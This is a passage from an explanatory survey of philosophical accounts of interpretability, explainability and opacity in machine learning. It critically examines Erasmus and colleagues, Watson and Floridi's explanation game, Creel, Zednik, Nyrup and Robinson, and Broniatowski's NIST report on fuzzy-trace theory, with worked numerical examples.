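But it also means we often can't tell whether a popular method produces interpretations that work. Erasmus and colleagues mention studies in which people did well with short lists of rules and linear models. Páez collects less encouraging evidence on other methods. In an experiment by Alqaraawi and colleagues, maps of the important parts of an image helped people very little in predicting a network's output for new images. Keane and colleagues surveyed 117 papers that evaluated counterfactual explanations, which say how an input would have to differ to change the output. Only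 36 of the papers included tests on users.

Erasmus and colleagues leave unclear whether an interpretation has to succeed. They define it as something people do "with the aim of" producing a more understandable explanation, and describe what it produces "when successful", which suggests that a failed attempt still counts. But they also want people to demand interpretable networks. If failed attempts counted, every network would meet that demand, because anyone can try, and the demand would be as empty as a demand for explainability is on their account. So "interpretable" has to mean that someone can interpret the network successfully, and whether they can depends on who has to understand it.

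### Easy but false

The flat line is easier to understand than network A's weights, and it approximates the network better than any other straight line. So it seems to qualify as an interpretation, although it misleads anyone who wants to know how x affects the output.

Erasmus and colleagues could reply that the flat line isn't an explanation, since they require explanations to describe the world accurately. But Páez argues that simple models of complex ones are always false, and so can't count as explanations for anyone who requires explanations to be true. If only explanations can be interpretations, then most of LIME's linear models and distilled trees aren't interpretations either, though they are the main examples the theory was supposed to cover.

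One fix would be to include the simple model's error in the interpretans. For inputs from −1 to 1, network A's output is always within 0.5 of 0.5, though it isn't always 0.5. This explains only why the output was between 0 and 1, and the reader can see how limited that explanation is. The tree with 99 end points would explain the output to within 0.01. With a large network, however, researchers may know a simple model's error only on the inputs they have tried.

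Páez would rather drop the requirement of truth. He thinks simple models can provide understanding if they are "true enough", much as Fleisher defends them as idealisations. He adds that they must be "causal enough" for users to see how the parts depend on each other. The flat line fails this test because it removes the only dependence there is. But how much causal structure a model has to show depends on the user, so "causal enough", like "more understandable", has to be specified for each case.

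### Do people start with an explanation?

Beisbart and Räz object that the theory doesn't describe what computer scientists do. Computer scientists who try to make a model more interpretable want to understand the model and its behaviour. They don't seem to have an explanation "on the table that they want to interpret".

Erasmus and colleagues can say that the list of weights is available to interpret, whether or not anyone calls it an explanation. That answer works for a researcher who simplifies the weights, but it is less convincing for LIME, which needs only the network's outputs. Someone can use LIME on a company's network without ever seeing the weights they are supposedly interpreting. We could still say that LIME's linear model and the list of weights are related in the right way, but interpretation would then be a relation between two explanations rather than "something that one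 does to an explanation".

Models that are simple from the start also don't fit the theory easily. Páez describes a method that learns short lists of if-then rules for predicting strokes. The lists are about as complex as the scoring systems doctors already use, and they predicted strokes about as well as one standard type of complex model trained on the same data. Doctors can read the rules directly, so there is no harder explanation to interpret. Under the theory, the lists are interpretable only in the trivial sense that they are their own interpretation.

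This gets the right answer but leaves out why people care about such models. Rudin wants people to use them instead of networks that need a second model to make them understandable. If "interpretable" covers both, we can't use the word to state that preference. Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, observes that most philosophers have concentrated on black boxes, and studies simpler models instead. A theory of interpretation that begins with an explanation nobody understands will naturally tell us more about black boxes than about simple models.

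For a similar reason, the theory offers little guidance to someone designing a new model. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) calls existing definitions of interpretability "unactionable" because it is unclear how to turn them into general design principles. Erasmus and colleagues require that people be able to find an explanation of the finished model that is easier to understand, but they don't say what would make such an explanation easier to find.

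They do offer a useful vocabulary for comparing methods, and Erasmus and Brunet have since argued that the methods also help to unify research on AI. For example, researchers can distil many different networks into trees, so the same technique helps to explain many systems. That is a fair point about the technique, but two trees distilled from different networks may have nothing in common, so a shared technique need not provide the shared explanation that Prasetya found missing.

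### The explanation game

Watson and Floridi's framework addresses some of these gaps by making the reader part of the definition. They imagine a game in which Alice wants to know why a model gave a certain output, and Bob helps her. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Alice says which other output she expected or wanted. If a network read a handwritten 1 as a 7, for example, she wants to know why it said 7 rather than 1. She also chooses the terms of the answer, such as curves and edges instead of pixels.
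2. Bob puts the inputs into Alice's terms, queries the network as often as he likes, and trains a simpler model on its answers.
3. Alice asks Bob's model what would happen if the input were different. Bob gives her its answers and tells her how large its errors are. She continues until she can predict the answers herself.
4. She uses what she has learned to decide what to do.

The explanation gets three scores. Accuracy depends on how closely Bob's model matches the network, and simplicity depends on how well Alice can predict Bob's model. Relevance is the expected value to Alice of the best action she can take once she has the explanation. An explanation is optimal if no other explanation improves one score without making another worse. Watson and Floridi prove that the players will find such explanations under certain conditions, including that Alice is perfectly rational. They admit that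 this is a weak kind of optimality, since every optimal explanation may still be too inaccurate or too complex for Alice to accept.

Erasmus and colleagues regard the game as a case of total and approximative interpretation. But the game tests whether Alice has understood, which their theory leaves open. The game also treats the list of weights differently than their theory does. If Bob writes out the whole formula of an image-recognition network, the formula is perfectly accurate but useless to Alice, because she could follow it only by doing the network's calculations herself.

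The flat line would get a perfect score for simplicity, because Alice would learn at once that the answer is always 0.5. Its accuracy score would be worse, which Bob would have to tell her. Whether she rejects it depends on how much error she will accept, so the game makes the problem easier to notice but doesn't rule the flat line out.

Relevance has no counterpart in Erasmus and colleagues' theory. Watson and Floridi illustrate relevance with a bank that lends only to people who are white or wealthy. Alice, who is poor and black, asks why it rejected her. The bank could answer that she is poor or that she is black. If all four combinations of race and wealth are equally common, the rules "reject the poor" and "reject black applicants" are each wrong about a quarter of applicants, and they are equally easy to understand. But Alice would learn only from the second that she may have grounds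 to sue.

In their example, suing is worth 5 to Alice if race was the reason and −1 if wealth was, and not suing is worth 0. At first she thinks the two reasons are equally likely. Hearing about race makes her 90% confident that race was the reason, so suing is worth 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 1 = 4.4. Hearing about wealth makes her 90% confident that wealth was the reason, so suing is worth 0.1 × 5 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.4, and she gets 0 by not suing. The explanation about race therefore scores higher for relevance.

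The example shows that accuracy and simplicity aren't enough, at least when Bob can mention only one factor. If he could mention two, he could say that the bank rejects everyone who is neither white nor wealthy. That explanation is accurate for every applicant, hardly more complicated, and gives Alice the information she needs.

The way the game measures relevance is more doubtful. Before Bob says anything, suing is worth 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 1 = 2 to Alice. The explanation about wealth lowers the value of her best option to 0, so she scores worse with it than with no explanation. Yet if another bank did reject her only because of her wealth, this explanation would save her from a lawsuit she would probably lose. The score is higher when the news is good, but it should be higher when the information improves her decision. A better measure would compare Alice's expected payoff from acting on the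 explanation with her expected payoff, given the same new information, from doing what she had planned. The explanation about wealth would then be worth 0.4 to her, because it stops her from suing, and the explanation about race would be worth nothing, because she was going to sue anyway.

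## Opacity and transparency: what is hidden, and from whom

In Watson and Floridi's explanation game, Bob can query the bank's model as often as he likes, and he wants Alice to understand it. Real applicants often face more obstacles. The bank may keep its program secret, the applicant may not know the technical terms, or the calculation may be too long for anyone to follow. Some philosophers start from obstacles like these and call a system **opaque** to people who lack knowledge they need about it, and **transparent** to people who have that knowledge.

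### What keeps people from knowing

Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, defines opacity for computational processes such as simulations. A process is **epistemically opaque** to a person at a given time if the person does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements" at that time. It is **essentially opaque** to them if the person's nature makes it impossible for them to know all of these elements.

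Network A is opaque to people only until they see its weights and do the arithmetic. The mammogram classifier is probably essentially opaque to everyone. A person doing one multiplication per second would need four months without sleep to use each of the classifier's 11 million weights once, and it uses most of them many times for each image.

Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objects that Humphreys doesn't make clear what counts as a relevant element. If every addition counts, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that each one is relevant. If the elements are larger, such as the classifier's 18 layers, a researcher can easily record each layer's output, and the classifier no longer seems opaque.

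Durán and Formanek avoid this problem by calling a process opaque if nobody can check by hand that it is correct. The classifier's whole calculation is too long to check, however we divide it up. But being able to check a calculation is not enough to understand it. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 100 inputs, 40 hidden units and about 8,000 weights. A patient person could check one of its calculations within a week and still have no idea what any hidden unit does. Beisbart's own definition covers this case, because it counts a method as opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise.

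People can also lack knowledge for reasons unrelated to the length of a calculation. Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, distinguishes three sources of opacity in systems such as spam filters and credit scoring:

- **Secrecy:** a company or state deliberately withholds information.
- **Lack of skill:** people can see the program but don't have the training to read it.
- **Scale:** machine learning produces calculations so large and so unlike human reasoning that even experts can't follow them.

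The blog post *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* criticizes Burrell for not defining opacity itself, and notes that the opacity due to scale is a variant of Humphreys's. Burrell's list of sources is still useful because each source needs a different remedy. Publishing a model's weights ends secrecy but does not remove the opacity due to scale. Rudin's term "black box" makes this distinction easy to forget because it covers both secret models and complicated ones.

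Nyrup and Robinson (2022), in *Explanatory pragmatism*, describe two further obstacles, which can remain even when a model is public, its reader is skilled and its rule is short. They imagine a program that uses traffic cameras to predict congestion at a junction. Its rule is that activity in a certain group of pixels makes congestion more likely. If the pixels are scattered across several cameras, nobody can say what they show. If they show a car park on the other side of the city, people know what they show but not why it matters. The rule makes sense only if they show something like the turn-off onto a main road to the junction. People can then work out when the rule might fail, for example when roadworks divert the traffic.

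### Algorithm, code and run

Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, sets aside secrecy and lack of skill and asks what skilled people may still not know about a system. Creel's answer divides transparency into three kinds:

- **Functional transparency** is knowing which algorithm a program carries out, that is, the high-level rules that take it from input to output.
- **Structural transparency** is knowing how the code realises that algorithm.
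- **Run transparency** is knowing what happened when the program ran on a particular occasion, including the hardware and data it used.

Climate modellers often lack functional transparency. They join many smaller models and add patches that have no basis in theory but make the combined model work. After enough patches, the program may no longer follow the algorithm its designers had in mind.

Cosmologists lacked structural transparency when two standard software packages contained unnoticed coding errors. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey found the errors only because they ran the same model in both packages and compared the results.

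Run transparency matters when the algorithm and code are correct but something else goes wrong. For example, cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of telescopes carried by high-altitude balloons. If this happened to a computer running network A, an output of 3, stored as 011, could become 111, which is 7. Studying the algorithm or the code would not explain the error.

Creel argues that people can have any of the three without the others. Network A can illustrate this if we suppose that its program loads the weights from a separate file:

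| Person | What they know | What they don't know |
|---|---|---|
| A mathematician told about the network | It adds the positive part of x to the positive part of −x (functional) | The code, or anything about a particular run |
| A programmer who has read the code but not the weights file | What each line does and how the lines fit together (structural) | Which function the weights produce, or anything about a particular run |
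| A technician with the records of one run | The sensor that supplied −3 was working, and so was the computer (run) | The algorithm or the code |

It is doubtful whether the programmer has structural transparency, which Creel defines as knowing how the code *realises* the algorithm. The programmer doesn't know which algorithm the network carries out, because the same code would return 2 × ReLU(x) if both incoming weights were 1. It is then hard to see how they could know how the code realises that algorithm. The example works only if knowing how the parts of the code fit together is enough. Creel seems to use this weaker sense for small neural networks, which people can trace neuron by neuron without learning why they classify images as they do.

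Creel also says that LIME provides a type of functional transparency, because it identifies the features that mattered most to one decision. This seems generous, since Creel accepts that the original system never builds anything like LIME's linear model, and knowing how a system behaves near one input falls well short of knowing its algorithm.

### Four questions about a refused loan

In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, Zednik (2019) also starts from Humphreys's definition, but holds that which elements are relevant depends on a person's role. Zednik uses Marr's three levels, which cover four questions, to work out what people in each role need to know.

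Marr illustrated his levels of analysis partly with a supermarket cash register. At the computational level, we ask *what* it does (it adds numbers) and *why* that is appropriate (a customer owes the sum of the prices). At the algorithmic level, we ask *how* it adds, perhaps digit by digit from the right, carrying when necessary. At the implementational level, we ask *where* this happens, in which wheels or chips.

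For Zednik, a what-question is about the function from a system's input states to its output states, while a why-question is about the regularity in the world that this function tracks. To answer a why-question, people have to examine the system's surroundings rather than its inner workings.

Suppose a bank uses a network to estimate the risk that applicants won't repay, and refuses a loan after the network returns 0.794. Zednik takes the roles from Tomsett and colleagues and matches them to questions roughly as follows:

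| Role | Person | Question | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The teller who enters the application | What? | The format for dates of birth, and which output to pass on |
| Executor | The employee who decides on the loan | Why? | That 0.794 means a relatively high risk |
| Decision-subject | The applicant | Why? | Which facts about her led to the refusal |
| Data-subject | An earlier borrower whose records trained the network | Why? | Which of his personal data the system contains |
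| Examiner | A regulator or lawyer | Why? | Whether the network associates foreign birth with risk |
| Creator | An engineer | How and where? | What happens between input and output, and in which hardware |

If the teller typed the date of birth in the wrong format, the error may have caused the applicant's bad score, and a method that highlights the most influential inputs could help the teller find it. The engineer needs to know more than which inputs mattered most. Zednik imagines that the network has combined many facts about applicants into a category that roughly means "foolhardy", and has put this applicant in it because she once lost money in a Ponzi scheme. An engineer who wants to change how the network treats such people has to find that category and see how it affects the score.

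How-questions are separate from what-questions because two systems can give the same outputs by different steps. Zednik discusses an experiment by Hupkes and colleagues on networks that evaluate expressions such as 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7). One strategy is to work out the brackets first: 2 − 3 = −1, then −1 + 7 = 6, then 5 − 6 = −1. Another is to keep a running total and flip the signs as needed: 5 − 2 = 3, then 3 + 3 = 6, then 6 − 7 = −1. Just after reading the 3, a network should hold −1 if it uses the first strategy and 6 if it uses the second. Hupkes and colleagues trained additional networks to read such values from the hidden units, and the results fitted the running total better.

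Zednik's matching of roles to questions is less convincing for the applicant. A why-answer might tell her that people with low incomes have often failed to repay. But how much more she would have to earn to get the loan is a what-question, because it concerns the function from inputs to outputs. Zednik defends limiting her to why-questions on the grounds that she owns her personal data, while the bank's supplier owns the structures that process them. That may be a reason to limit what she has a *right* to know, but it doesn't show that she needs to know less.

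The examiner may also need to look inside the network. Suppose the network never receives applicants' places of birth but does receive their addresses. A regulator could tell from the scores alone that foreign-born applicants do worse. But the regulator would probably have to study the network's hidden units to find out whether it uses the address to infer who is foreign-born or only to estimate local house prices. Zednik assigns why-questions to examiners in the detailed discussion, but in the conclusion assigns how-questions to examiners as well as creators.

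### Interpretable to whom?

Zednik concludes that there are many black box problems, because the same system is opaque to different people for different reasons. Nyrup and Robinson include the audience in their definition of explainability. Something is explainable by an explainer to an audience to the extent that the explainer can give the audience information that lets them draw the inferences they need for a certain purpose. A system's explainability is therefore not well defined until an audience and a purpose are specified.

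The people discussing the system set the purpose, and they may not be the audience. If a bank says its network is explainable to applicants, it may mean that applicants can find out how to apply more successfully. A campaigner who denies this may mean that applicants can't find out whether the bank discriminated against them. The bank and the campaigner could agree on every fact about the network and about what applicants understand. Nyrup and Robinson think such disagreements are really about what applicants *should* be able to do, and that it is better to argue about that openly.

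Their main example is a model that predicts whether patients with disorders of consciousness after a brain injury will recover within 12 months. It is a linear function of nine inputs, including the patient's age and measurements of brain activity, and was 88% accurate on patients who were not in its training data. Its developers, Song and colleagues, called it interpretable. Nyrup and Robinson judge it separately for three purposes:

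- **Research:** Neuroscientists can easily see what the model relies on and compare it with earlier studies, so it is highly explainable to them.
- **Use in a new hospital:** Depression, antidepressants and childhood poverty can all affect activity in one of the brain networks that the model relies on. Doctors don't know whether its correlations would hold among patients who differ in such ways, so for this purpose it is not fully explainable.
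- **Treating a patient:** If a blood test contradicts the model, doctors need to know how the two kinds of evidence are related, and often nobody knows.

One could object that the model is equally transparent in all three cases. Everyone can see the nine inputs and how the model combines them, but the doctors lack knowledge of the brain. This seems a clearer description of the problem, since the doctors need research on patients, and studying the model further would not help them. Nyrup and Robinson can accept much of this, because they say that the information an audience needs may not be an explanation *of* the system. But then their use of "explainable" covers much that has little to do with the system.

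Nyrup and Robinson's definition also allows some strange explanations. They imagine a patient's relatives who believe in astrology and ask why a system predicted that the patient won't recover. If the only purpose is to help the relatives tell a coherent story about the illness, true or not, then the position of the stars is a good explanation. They reply that people nearly always want the story to be true as well, and that giving relatives only a comforting story could be manipulative. These are reasons not to tell the relatives about the stars, but people who want "explanation" to exclude such falsehoods will still prefer another definition.

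Nyrup has since revised the framework with other colleagues. The abstract in Aarhus University's *New article by Rune Nyrup* (2026) argues for treating explanations as interaction rather than a transfer of information. Morreale, Serrà and Mitsufuji (2026) suggest that explanations may emerge as people, data, tools and the model come together in a particular setting, rather than reside in the model.

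### What doesn't depend on who asks

Greif observes in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that people use "opacity" both for a property of AI systems and for the situation of those who deal with them. The argument that opacity is relative to the person is strong for the second use, but many facts about the system are the same for everyone. Network A has four weights, whether or not anyone can read them. When x is 2, silencing its negative-side unit changes nothing. Whether a bank keeps a record of each decision doesn't depend on who is looking, and neither does whether changing only an applicant's place of birth changes her score. Explanations may emerge only when people get involved, as Morreale and colleagues suggest, but these facts limit which explanations can be true.

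Erasmus and colleagues define an explanation without mentioning its audience, so they could accept most of what Nyrup and Robinson say about good explanations and still deny that what makes an explanation good determines what is explainable.

Even if interpretability is relative to an audience, people can sensibly call a model interpretable without naming one. "Poisonous" is relative too, since chocolate poisons dogs but not people, yet people understand a bottle labelled "poison". Beisbart suggests that when we don't specify a person, we can take "opaque" to mean opaque to a human being, or to a scientist, of average ability. By that standard, Network A is interpretable and the mammogram classifier is not, wherever exactly we put the average. The shorthand works less well for the model of recovery from brain injury, because scientists of the same ability can still have different purposes.

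Regulators face the same difficulty when they try to set one standard. In 2018, a committee of the UK House of Lords said that no AI system with a substantial impact on someone's life should be deployed unless it can give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. When it made this demand, the committee didn't specify whom the explanation has to satisfy.

It seems better for a regulator to write the audience and purpose into a rule than to limit something that is the same for everyone, such as the number of inputs. The model with nine inputs would probably meet such a limit, but doctors still couldn't tell whether it was safe to use in a new hospital. A rule for banks might require that refused applicants with no technical training be able to work out which changes would have got them the loan. Every bank would face the same standard, and researchers could test it on a sample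 of applicants. Investigations of discrimination would need a separate rule.

Some requirements make sense for any audience. Mittelstadt uses "traceability" to mean keeping the data that people need to investigate a system's behaviour, and points out that without the right data nobody can explain a decision afterwards. If the bank has overwritten the version of the network that refused the loan, then the applicant, the regulator and the bank's own engineers are all unable to explain the refusal. Zednik suggests that people who can't understand a system themselves may sometimes have to rely on an expert witness in court, and the expert would need the same data.

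## Explanation as mechanism, interpretation as meaning: the NIST report

An engineer who repairs a bank's network and an applicant whose loan it refused need different information about the same decision. Broniatowski (2021), in *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, reserves one of the two contested words for what each of them needs. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency that develops standards and methods of measurement, published the report in April 2021. Its two main definitions are roughly these:

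- An **explanation** describes the mechanism, or implementation, that produced an output, often so that somebody can improve the system.
- An **interpretation** says what the output means in context, given what the system is for and what its user wants and values.

When a car's "check engine" light comes on, the explanation might be that the car's computer has detected an irregular flow of fuel. The interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic. The mechanic needs to know more, and reads a diagnostic code that can show whether the fault is in the engine or only in the sensor. The driver should go to the mechanic in either case, so the interpretation can safely leave out the mechanism.

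Rudin uses the words almost the other way round. A short list of rules that people can read is interpretable in Rudin's sense but mainly explainable in Broniatowski's. Erasmus and colleagues also use "interpretation" differently. They mean starting from an explanation and making it easier to understand, but Broniatowski's driver has no explanation to start from.

Suppose network A measures how far a room is from its target temperature, and returns 3. The explanation is that x was −3 and the negative-side unit flipped it. The interpretation might be that the room is uncomfortable and somebody should adjust the heating. In a warehouse where three degrees do no harm, the interpretation would be that nobody needs to do anything, though the explanation would be the same. But someone who knows only the output and its interpretation can't tell whether to turn the heating up or down, because the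 network has dropped the sign.

Broniatowski also describes the difference as one between asking *how* and asking *why*, and illustrates it with the engineer Jens Rasmussen's hierarchy of functions. For a lending system, the levels from top to bottom are recommending loans, working out credit scores, the neural network that does this, the computation, and the physical machine. Moving down the hierarchy answers how-questions, and moving up answers why-questions. This makes the distinction more relative than the definitions suggest. From "It works out a credit score", an applicant learns how the system reaches its recommendation, while an engineer learns why the network is there.

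### The antibiotic recommendation

Broniatowski's main medical example is a system that advises doctors on whether to prescribe antibiotics for infections of the nose and throat. Antibiotics work on bacteria but not on viruses. The system estimates a 5–10% chance that one patient's illness is bacterial, and it recommends neither antibiotics nor further tests.

The system uses logistic regression, which gives each symptom a coefficient. To explain the recommendation, we would list the coefficients and the patient's symptoms and do the arithmetic. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model starts from −2.4, adds 1.0 because the patient has a fever, and subtracts 1.1 because she has a cough. The total is −2.5. Logistic regression turns a total *s* into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which gives 7.6%. The explanation is complete once we add that this is below the level at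 which the system would recommend tests or treatment.

The interpretation starts from the values that getting better is good, and that side effects and contributing to antibiotic resistance, which could harm other people, are bad. Broniatowski's system would relate the same recommendation to these values by showing the doctor that antibiotics have a "virtually nil" chance of helping, could have uncomfortable side effects, and could harm others if used unnecessarily.

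However, "virtually nil" is a strange description of a 5–10% chance that the illness is bacterial, or one patient in every ten to twenty. It is partly defensible because some bacterial infections clear up without treatment, so antibiotics would help fewer patients than that. But Broniatowski also says that an expert might reasonably prescribe them because "it's better to be safe than sorry", and that expert physicians treat even a very low probability of bacterial illness in a very sick patient as something they can't neglect. The system and the expert may therefore interpret the same number differently, and telling doctors that the chance is virtually nil implies that the remaining risk doesn't matter.

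The interpretation also contains information that did not come from the model. The regression has no coefficient for side effects or for resistance, so its designers would have to add these considerations and decide how much they matter. Broniatowski accepts this and leaves open how far anyone could automate the process.

### Gist and verbatim representations

Broniatowski bases the distinction on **fuzzy-trace theory**, which the psychologists Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd developed to explain memory and decision making. According to the theory, people form several mental representations of a piece of information at once. A **verbatim** representation keeps the exact details, such as "a 6.1342% chance of rain". A **gist** representation keeps the simple meaning, such as "essentially no chance of rain", and depends on what the person already knows.

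The theory makes three claims that matter here:

- **People form the representations in parallel.** They don't work out the gist from the verbatim details, so someone can grasp what a result means without being able to follow the calculation, or the reverse.
- **People prefer the least precise representation that still decides the matter.** If one option has some risk and the other has none, they use that difference. If both have some risk, they ask which has more. They turn to exact numbers only when the simpler comparisons don't help.
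- **Experts rely on gist more than novices do.** NASA engineers, for example, thought about cargo launches in terms of whether a choice was "costly" or "costless". Broniatowski regards this as a sign of skill, because experts know which details they can ignore.

The parallel claim matters most for the definitions. On Broniatowski's account, people can understand what an output means without first learning how the system produced it. A better explanation therefore doesn't always lead to a better interpretation, and a designer who gives users more detail about the mechanism may not help them at all.

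But gist and verbatim don't match interpretation and explanation very well. The output "7.6%" is verbatim, yet it doesn't explain how the model reached it. "The sensor is broken" is a simple, meaningful statement about a mechanism, so it seems to be the gist of an explanation. Broniatowski says only that explanations are *closer* to verbatim representations than interpretations are. The definitions classify statements by their subject, rather than by precision and meaning as the theory does for representations. Evidence that people separate gist from exact detail therefore doesn't yet show that they separate what an output means from what produced it.

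### Four classifiers

Broniatowski illustrates the theory with a table of four hypothetical programs (the caption mentions three) that detect malicious accounts on a social media platform. **Accuracy** is the share of all accounts that a program classifies correctly. **Precision** is the share of flagged accounts that are malicious, and **recall** is the share of malicious accounts that the program flags. The **F1 score** is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The right-hand column below is an addition, calculated from precision and recall on the assumption that half of the accounts are malicious.

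| Program | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy implied by precision and recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 0.267 | 0.563 | 0.897 | 0.692 | 0.600 |
| Support vector machine | 0.732 | 1.000 | 0.716 | 0.834 | 0.858 |
| k-nearest-neighbour | 0.524 | 0.834 | 0.637 | 0.722 | 0.755 |
| Logistic regression | 0.907 | 0.859 | 0.617 | 0.718 | 0.758 |

Broniatowski imagines a computer scientist who begins with the simplest distinction, between some accuracy and none. With two equally common classes, tossing a coin would be right half the time, so the k-nearest-neighbour program's 52.4% amounts to no accuracy. The Naive Bayes program's 26.7% amounts to *some* accuracy, because there are only two possible answers and reversing each of the program's answers would make it right 73.3% of the time. Reversing coin tosses would still be right only half the time. A novice who just compared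 the percentages would rank the two programs in the wrong order.

Three programs now have some accuracy, so the computer scientist asks which has the most, and the answer is logistic regression. But logistic regression has higher precision and lower recall than Naive Bayes, so "more" and "less" don't settle which of the two is better overall. Someone could use F1 as an exact rule. Broniatowski says that the two have equal F1 scores, so a person following the rule would be indifferent between them. The table, however, gives 0.718 for logistic regression and 0.692 for Naive Bayes, so logistic regression ranks higher by that rule.

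The support vector machine has the highest F1 score and perfect precision. High precision matters because Broniatowski assumes that removing an innocent person's account is much worse than missing a malicious one. A novice would choose the support vector machine, but Broniatowski's expert thinks its perfect precision is "too good to be true", suspects a fault in the implementation, and chooses logistic regression.

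Some of the table's accuracies are impossible, which is a bigger problem than the F1 scores. Suppose there are 1,000 malicious accounts. Naive Bayes flags 897 of them, and since these are only 56.3% of everything it flags, it also flags about 696 innocent accounts. If there are no other innocent accounts, it is right about 897 of 1,696 accounts, or 52.9%. Any other innocent accounts would be ones it classified correctly, which would raise its accuracy, so it can't be as low as 26.7%. By the same reasoning, the k-nearest-neighbour program must be at least 56.5% accurate. With equal numbers of malicious and innocent accounts, it would be 75.5% accurate, almost the same as logistic regression.

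This doesn't affect the general point about reversing answers. But the expert in the example rejects the k-nearest-neighbour program because its accuracy is "essentially" nil, even though its precision and recall show that it works. Reversing Naive Bayes would also be a mistake, because it would then catch only 10.3% of malicious accounts. Someone who checked the exact numbers would do better here than someone who trusted the gist.

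Perfect precision that looks "too good to be true" seems to be a good reason to look for an explanation before choosing a different program, which is not the conclusion Broniatowski draws. A program can achieve perfect precision by flagging only a handful of obvious cases, but this one flags 71.6% of malicious accounts. There may still be a fault, such as test accounts that were also in the training data, and the way to find out is to examine how the program works.

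### Differences between people

People also differ in how they handle exact information, and Broniatowski considers several traits that might predict this. **Numeracy** is skill with numbers. **Need for cognition** is a preference for mental effort, which researchers measure by asking people whether they agree with statements such as "I only think as hard as I have to". The **Cognitive Reflection Test** measures whether people override a tempting wrong answer. In one question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

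Numerate people are better able to use exact figures, and people with a high need for cognition are more willing to use them. Broniatowski concludes that designers should tailor a system's output to its users, and that no single measure of interpretability or explainability will apply to everyone. A measure could still be defined relative to the skills and traits that designers expect in a particular audience. Nyrup and Robinson similarly hold that explainability depends on the audience's knowledge and purposes, and Broniatowski adds psychological traits to these.

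The report's direct evidence for two separate constructs comes from a small study, *The Role of Individual User Differences in Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning* (Gleaves, Schwartz and Broniatowski, 2020). Participants tried out systems that build machine learning models automatically, then rated the systems. The researchers analysed 39 combined ratings from 43 people and found four groups of ratings that rose and fell together, including one about making sense of the results and another about seeing how the system had produced them. Scores on these two groups had a correlation of 0.33, where 1 would mean that they always rose and fell together.

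This fits Broniatowski's distinction, but 43 people is a very small sample for sorting 39 ratings into groups. One rating also fits badly, because people's agreement that they could "explain the reasoning behind the predictions" looks like a measure of whether they understood the mechanism, but it was more closely associated with making sense of the results (0.64) than with seeing how the system produced them (0.54).

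The findings on traits are also mixed. A combination of objective numeracy and cognitive reflection predicted how well people said they could make sense of the results. A second combination, which included need for cognition, extraversion and conscientiousness, did not. No trait significantly predicted whether people could see how the system worked. So the study gives some support to tailoring output to people's numeracy, but hardly any to tailoring it to their need for cognition.

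### Does the theory carry over to AI?

Some of the best-known evidence for fuzzy-trace theory comes from choices about risk. In one problem, a disease threatens 600 people. Most people would rather save 200 for certain than take a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. But if the certain option is described as 400 people dying, most people prefer the gamble, although the numbers are the same. According to fuzzy-trace theory, this happens because people compare "some are saved" with "some or none are saved" in the first case, and "some die" with "some or none die" in the second.

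Reyna and Brainerd tested this by leaving out the part of the gamble that mentions a zero, such as the two-thirds chance of saving nobody, and the difference between the two versions largely disappeared. That is hard to explain if people multiply probabilities by outcomes, because the zero adds nothing to the total. It is good evidence that "some" and "none" matter to people, though leaving out words might also change what people take the options to be. Broniatowski considers the theory more predictive than its main rivals, but relies heavily on his own work and that of Reyna and her collaborators for that judgement.

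*Impact of gist intervention on automated system interpretability and user decision making* describes a later experiment that tested the theory on a program's output. In it, 205 online workers used a tool called Information Tracer to judge whether a web link was part of a coordinated misinformation campaign. The tool reports, for example, how many social media platforms a link has spread to. Everyone read a tutorial on how the tool calculates its numbers. About half also read what the numbers mean: a high score might indicate a campaign, because a link on more platforms can reach and manipulate more people, and most links score 1 or lower.

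People who read the extra tutorial were better at telling a link with no signs of coordination from links with some signs of it. The effect was fairly small, accounting for about 4% of the variation in ratings that the researchers' other factors left unexplained. The result also doesn't show that these people formed a different kind of mental representation. The others never learned why the numbers were relevant to the task, so almost any theory would predict them to do worse. The extra tutorial also included a causal account of why campaigns spread links across platforms, which is close to an explanation, though of the campaigns rather than the tool.

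Studies of doctors come closer to the antibiotic example. Kostopoulou, Arora and Pálfi (2022), in *Using cancer risk algorithms to improve risk estimates and referral decisions*, showed an algorithm's estimates of cancer risk to 157 British general practitioners. The doctors' inclination to refer the patient to a specialist changed 26% of the time, and their decision reversed 3% of the time. Giving them information about the algorithm made them view it more favourably but had no discernible effect on their decisions.

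A larger study, *Determinants of physicians' referrals for suspected cancer given a risk-prediction algorithm* (Kostopoulou, Pálfi and colleagues, 2025), asked 200 general practitioners about nine imaginary patients with possible bowel cancer. The doctors classified each patient's risk as negligible, low, medium or high, saw the algorithm's percentage estimate, and could then change their answers. Those who thought referrals bring patients large benefits were more likely to refer, and seeing the algorithm's estimate did not significantly weaken this association.

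The two studies support Broniatowski's claim that people need to connect a number with their values before they act on it. They don't show that doctors naturally think in four categories of risk, because the researchers in the 2025 study supplied the categories. The 2022 study is weak evidence about explanations in Broniatowski's sense, because the information in it seems to have covered how researchers developed and tested the algorithm, not how it reached each estimate.

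A percentage is also the easiest case for fuzzy-trace theory, since psychologists developed much of it with numbers. A language model may instead return computer code, where the gist ("this sorts the list") can be right even though one wrong character makes the program fail. The theory covers memory for texts, so it could describe how a programmer forms an impression of the code. But the programmer still has to check the exact text before using it, even though people generally prefer gist.

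### When a gist misleads

One of Broniatowski's own examples shows why leaving out the mechanism can be dangerous. A person who wants to go to the beach sees the 6.1342% chance of rain, concludes that it essentially won't rain, and goes. A meteorologist who looks at the model's equations recognises the signs of a cold front, realises that rain is a real possibility, and does something else. Both want to stay dry and have the same number, but knowing how the model produced it leads the meteorologist to interpret it differently.

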